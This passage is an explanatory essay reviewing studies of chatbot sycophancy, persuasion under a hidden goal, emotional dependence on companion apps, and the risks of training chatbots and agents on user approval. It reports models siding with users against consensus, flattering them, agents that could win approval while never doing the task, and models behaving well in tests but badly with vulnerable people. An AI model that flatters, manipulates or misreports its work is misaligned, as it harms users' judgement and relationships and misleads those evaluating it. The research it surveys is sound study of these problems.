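Experiments with real people have found milder effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

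The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that people also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Participants stated these intentions just after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

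*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic staff, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Software flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

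When people had apparently come to believe something false, their ratings were still above average, but when they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it drafted and then regretting it, their ratings were well below average. People seem to rate a chatbot lower for harm they notice, and training on their ratings would not reduce harm they don't notice. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing answers by its scores did not change the problem much.

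Chatbots can also influence people by arguing with them. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as promoting one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. A comparison group read cards with similarly one-sided information. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the experiments measure what a chatbot can do under instruction, not what training on user approval would lead it to attempt.

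Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the number of facts in a reply affected persuasion more than tailoring the reply to the person did. This gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot needs to know someone's weaknesses to persuade them, at least about politics.

The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with others. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people who used the chatbot for longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. However, loneliness may have led them to use it more.

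A Stanford study of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, has the same limitation. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that among people with few friends, heavy use went with lower well-being. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, December 2026) describes a review which concluded that the 12 studies it covered do not prove true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

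### What do companion apps and agents aim for?

A companion app can encourage dependence without learning from user ratings. When people try to delete their accounts, Character.AI shows them a message saying they will lose "the love we shared", according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The example comes from a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they might be addicted to chatbots. The posts can't show how common the problem is, but the company chose the message, much as companies choose the weights in a feed.

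OpenAI writes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't try to hold people's attention, and cares more about whether they got what they came for than about how long they spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Whether users return is probably a better proxy than time spent, because someone who gets a good answer in a minute may come back tomorrow. But return visits don't show whether people come back for useful advice or out of dependence. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the most dependent Claude users asked whether to shower or eat first. Such a person might return every day and be grateful each time.

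Published rules have not been enough to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, but no release test checked for it before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI then promised to add such tests and to block releases over problems of behaviour and personality if necessary. Karen Shen, who led the Reddit study, considers companies' recent limits on emotional reliance an improvement but insufficient. The law may not prevent sycophancy either. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Mild flattery might never meet that standard, even if it occurs in a million conversations.

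Personal agents, which book, buy and send messages for people, add another problem because users can't see much of what they do. In the booking experiment, users rated the chatbot's description of its work and couldn't check the work itself. An agent trained on such ratings could get a thumbs-up from a user who only later discovers that it never booked the ticket. A company could avoid this by rewarding the agent only if the ticket exists. That is harder for advice, which often has no result anyone can check. There is little public evidence about how much companies train their agents on user approval.

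People's attachment to a chatbot can also make the chatbot harder to correct. In February 2026, users protested against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o, which fans had already saved once. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. GPT-4o had no part in organising the protest, and OpenAI was determined to go ahead with the retirement.

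### Did feeds foretell this?

Someone who had studied feeds could have predicted much of this. Companies trained chatbots on a quick sign of approval, but users approved of things that didn't serve them, and the chatbots still did well on tests that measured approval. In Meta's experiment, users gave more hearts as the chatbot became less helpful, much as YouTube's use of clicks once rewarded misleading thumbnails. This can happen even if a chatbot has no hidden aims of its own. Williams and colleagues expect the commercial forces that shaped recommendation algorithms to shape chatbots too.

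Chatbots can find harmful tactics more easily than feeds can. In the earlier example of user tampering, a recommender had to show several unpopular posts in a row before it gained anything, whereas a chatbot can gain from a single false sentence. A chatbot can also already flatter and lie, because it has learned from human writing, so training only has to make it do so more often. Williams and colleagues' models became harmful within a few rounds of training. A feed can pick out vulnerable people too, for example by showing diet videos to teenagers at risk of eating disorders, but only if somebody has made those videos.

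These chatbots are less clearly deceptive in the sense that most worries safety researchers. They learned to repeat what had earned approval in conversations of one or two turns, which is closer to Shah's description of ordinary reinforcement learning than to a plan for escaping human control. They passed the public tests because those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, and nothing in the experiment suggests they were trying to pass. But testers face much the same problem as they would with a deceptive system, because the chatbots behave well during evaluation and badly with vulnerable people.

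Chatbots also differ from feeds in who takes part. On a feed, thousands of people write posts, copy one another and reward their own side's outrage. A chatbot conversation is private and the company's model writes every reply, so group behaviour can't explain the effects that Cheng and colleagues measured, and it is easier to say who is responsible. But privacy also means that nobody else can object to a bad answer.

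A private chatbot can still worsen relations between people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites tests in which models, in 48% of cases, endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If two people who had quarrelled each described the argument to the same chatbot, it could tell both of them that they were right.
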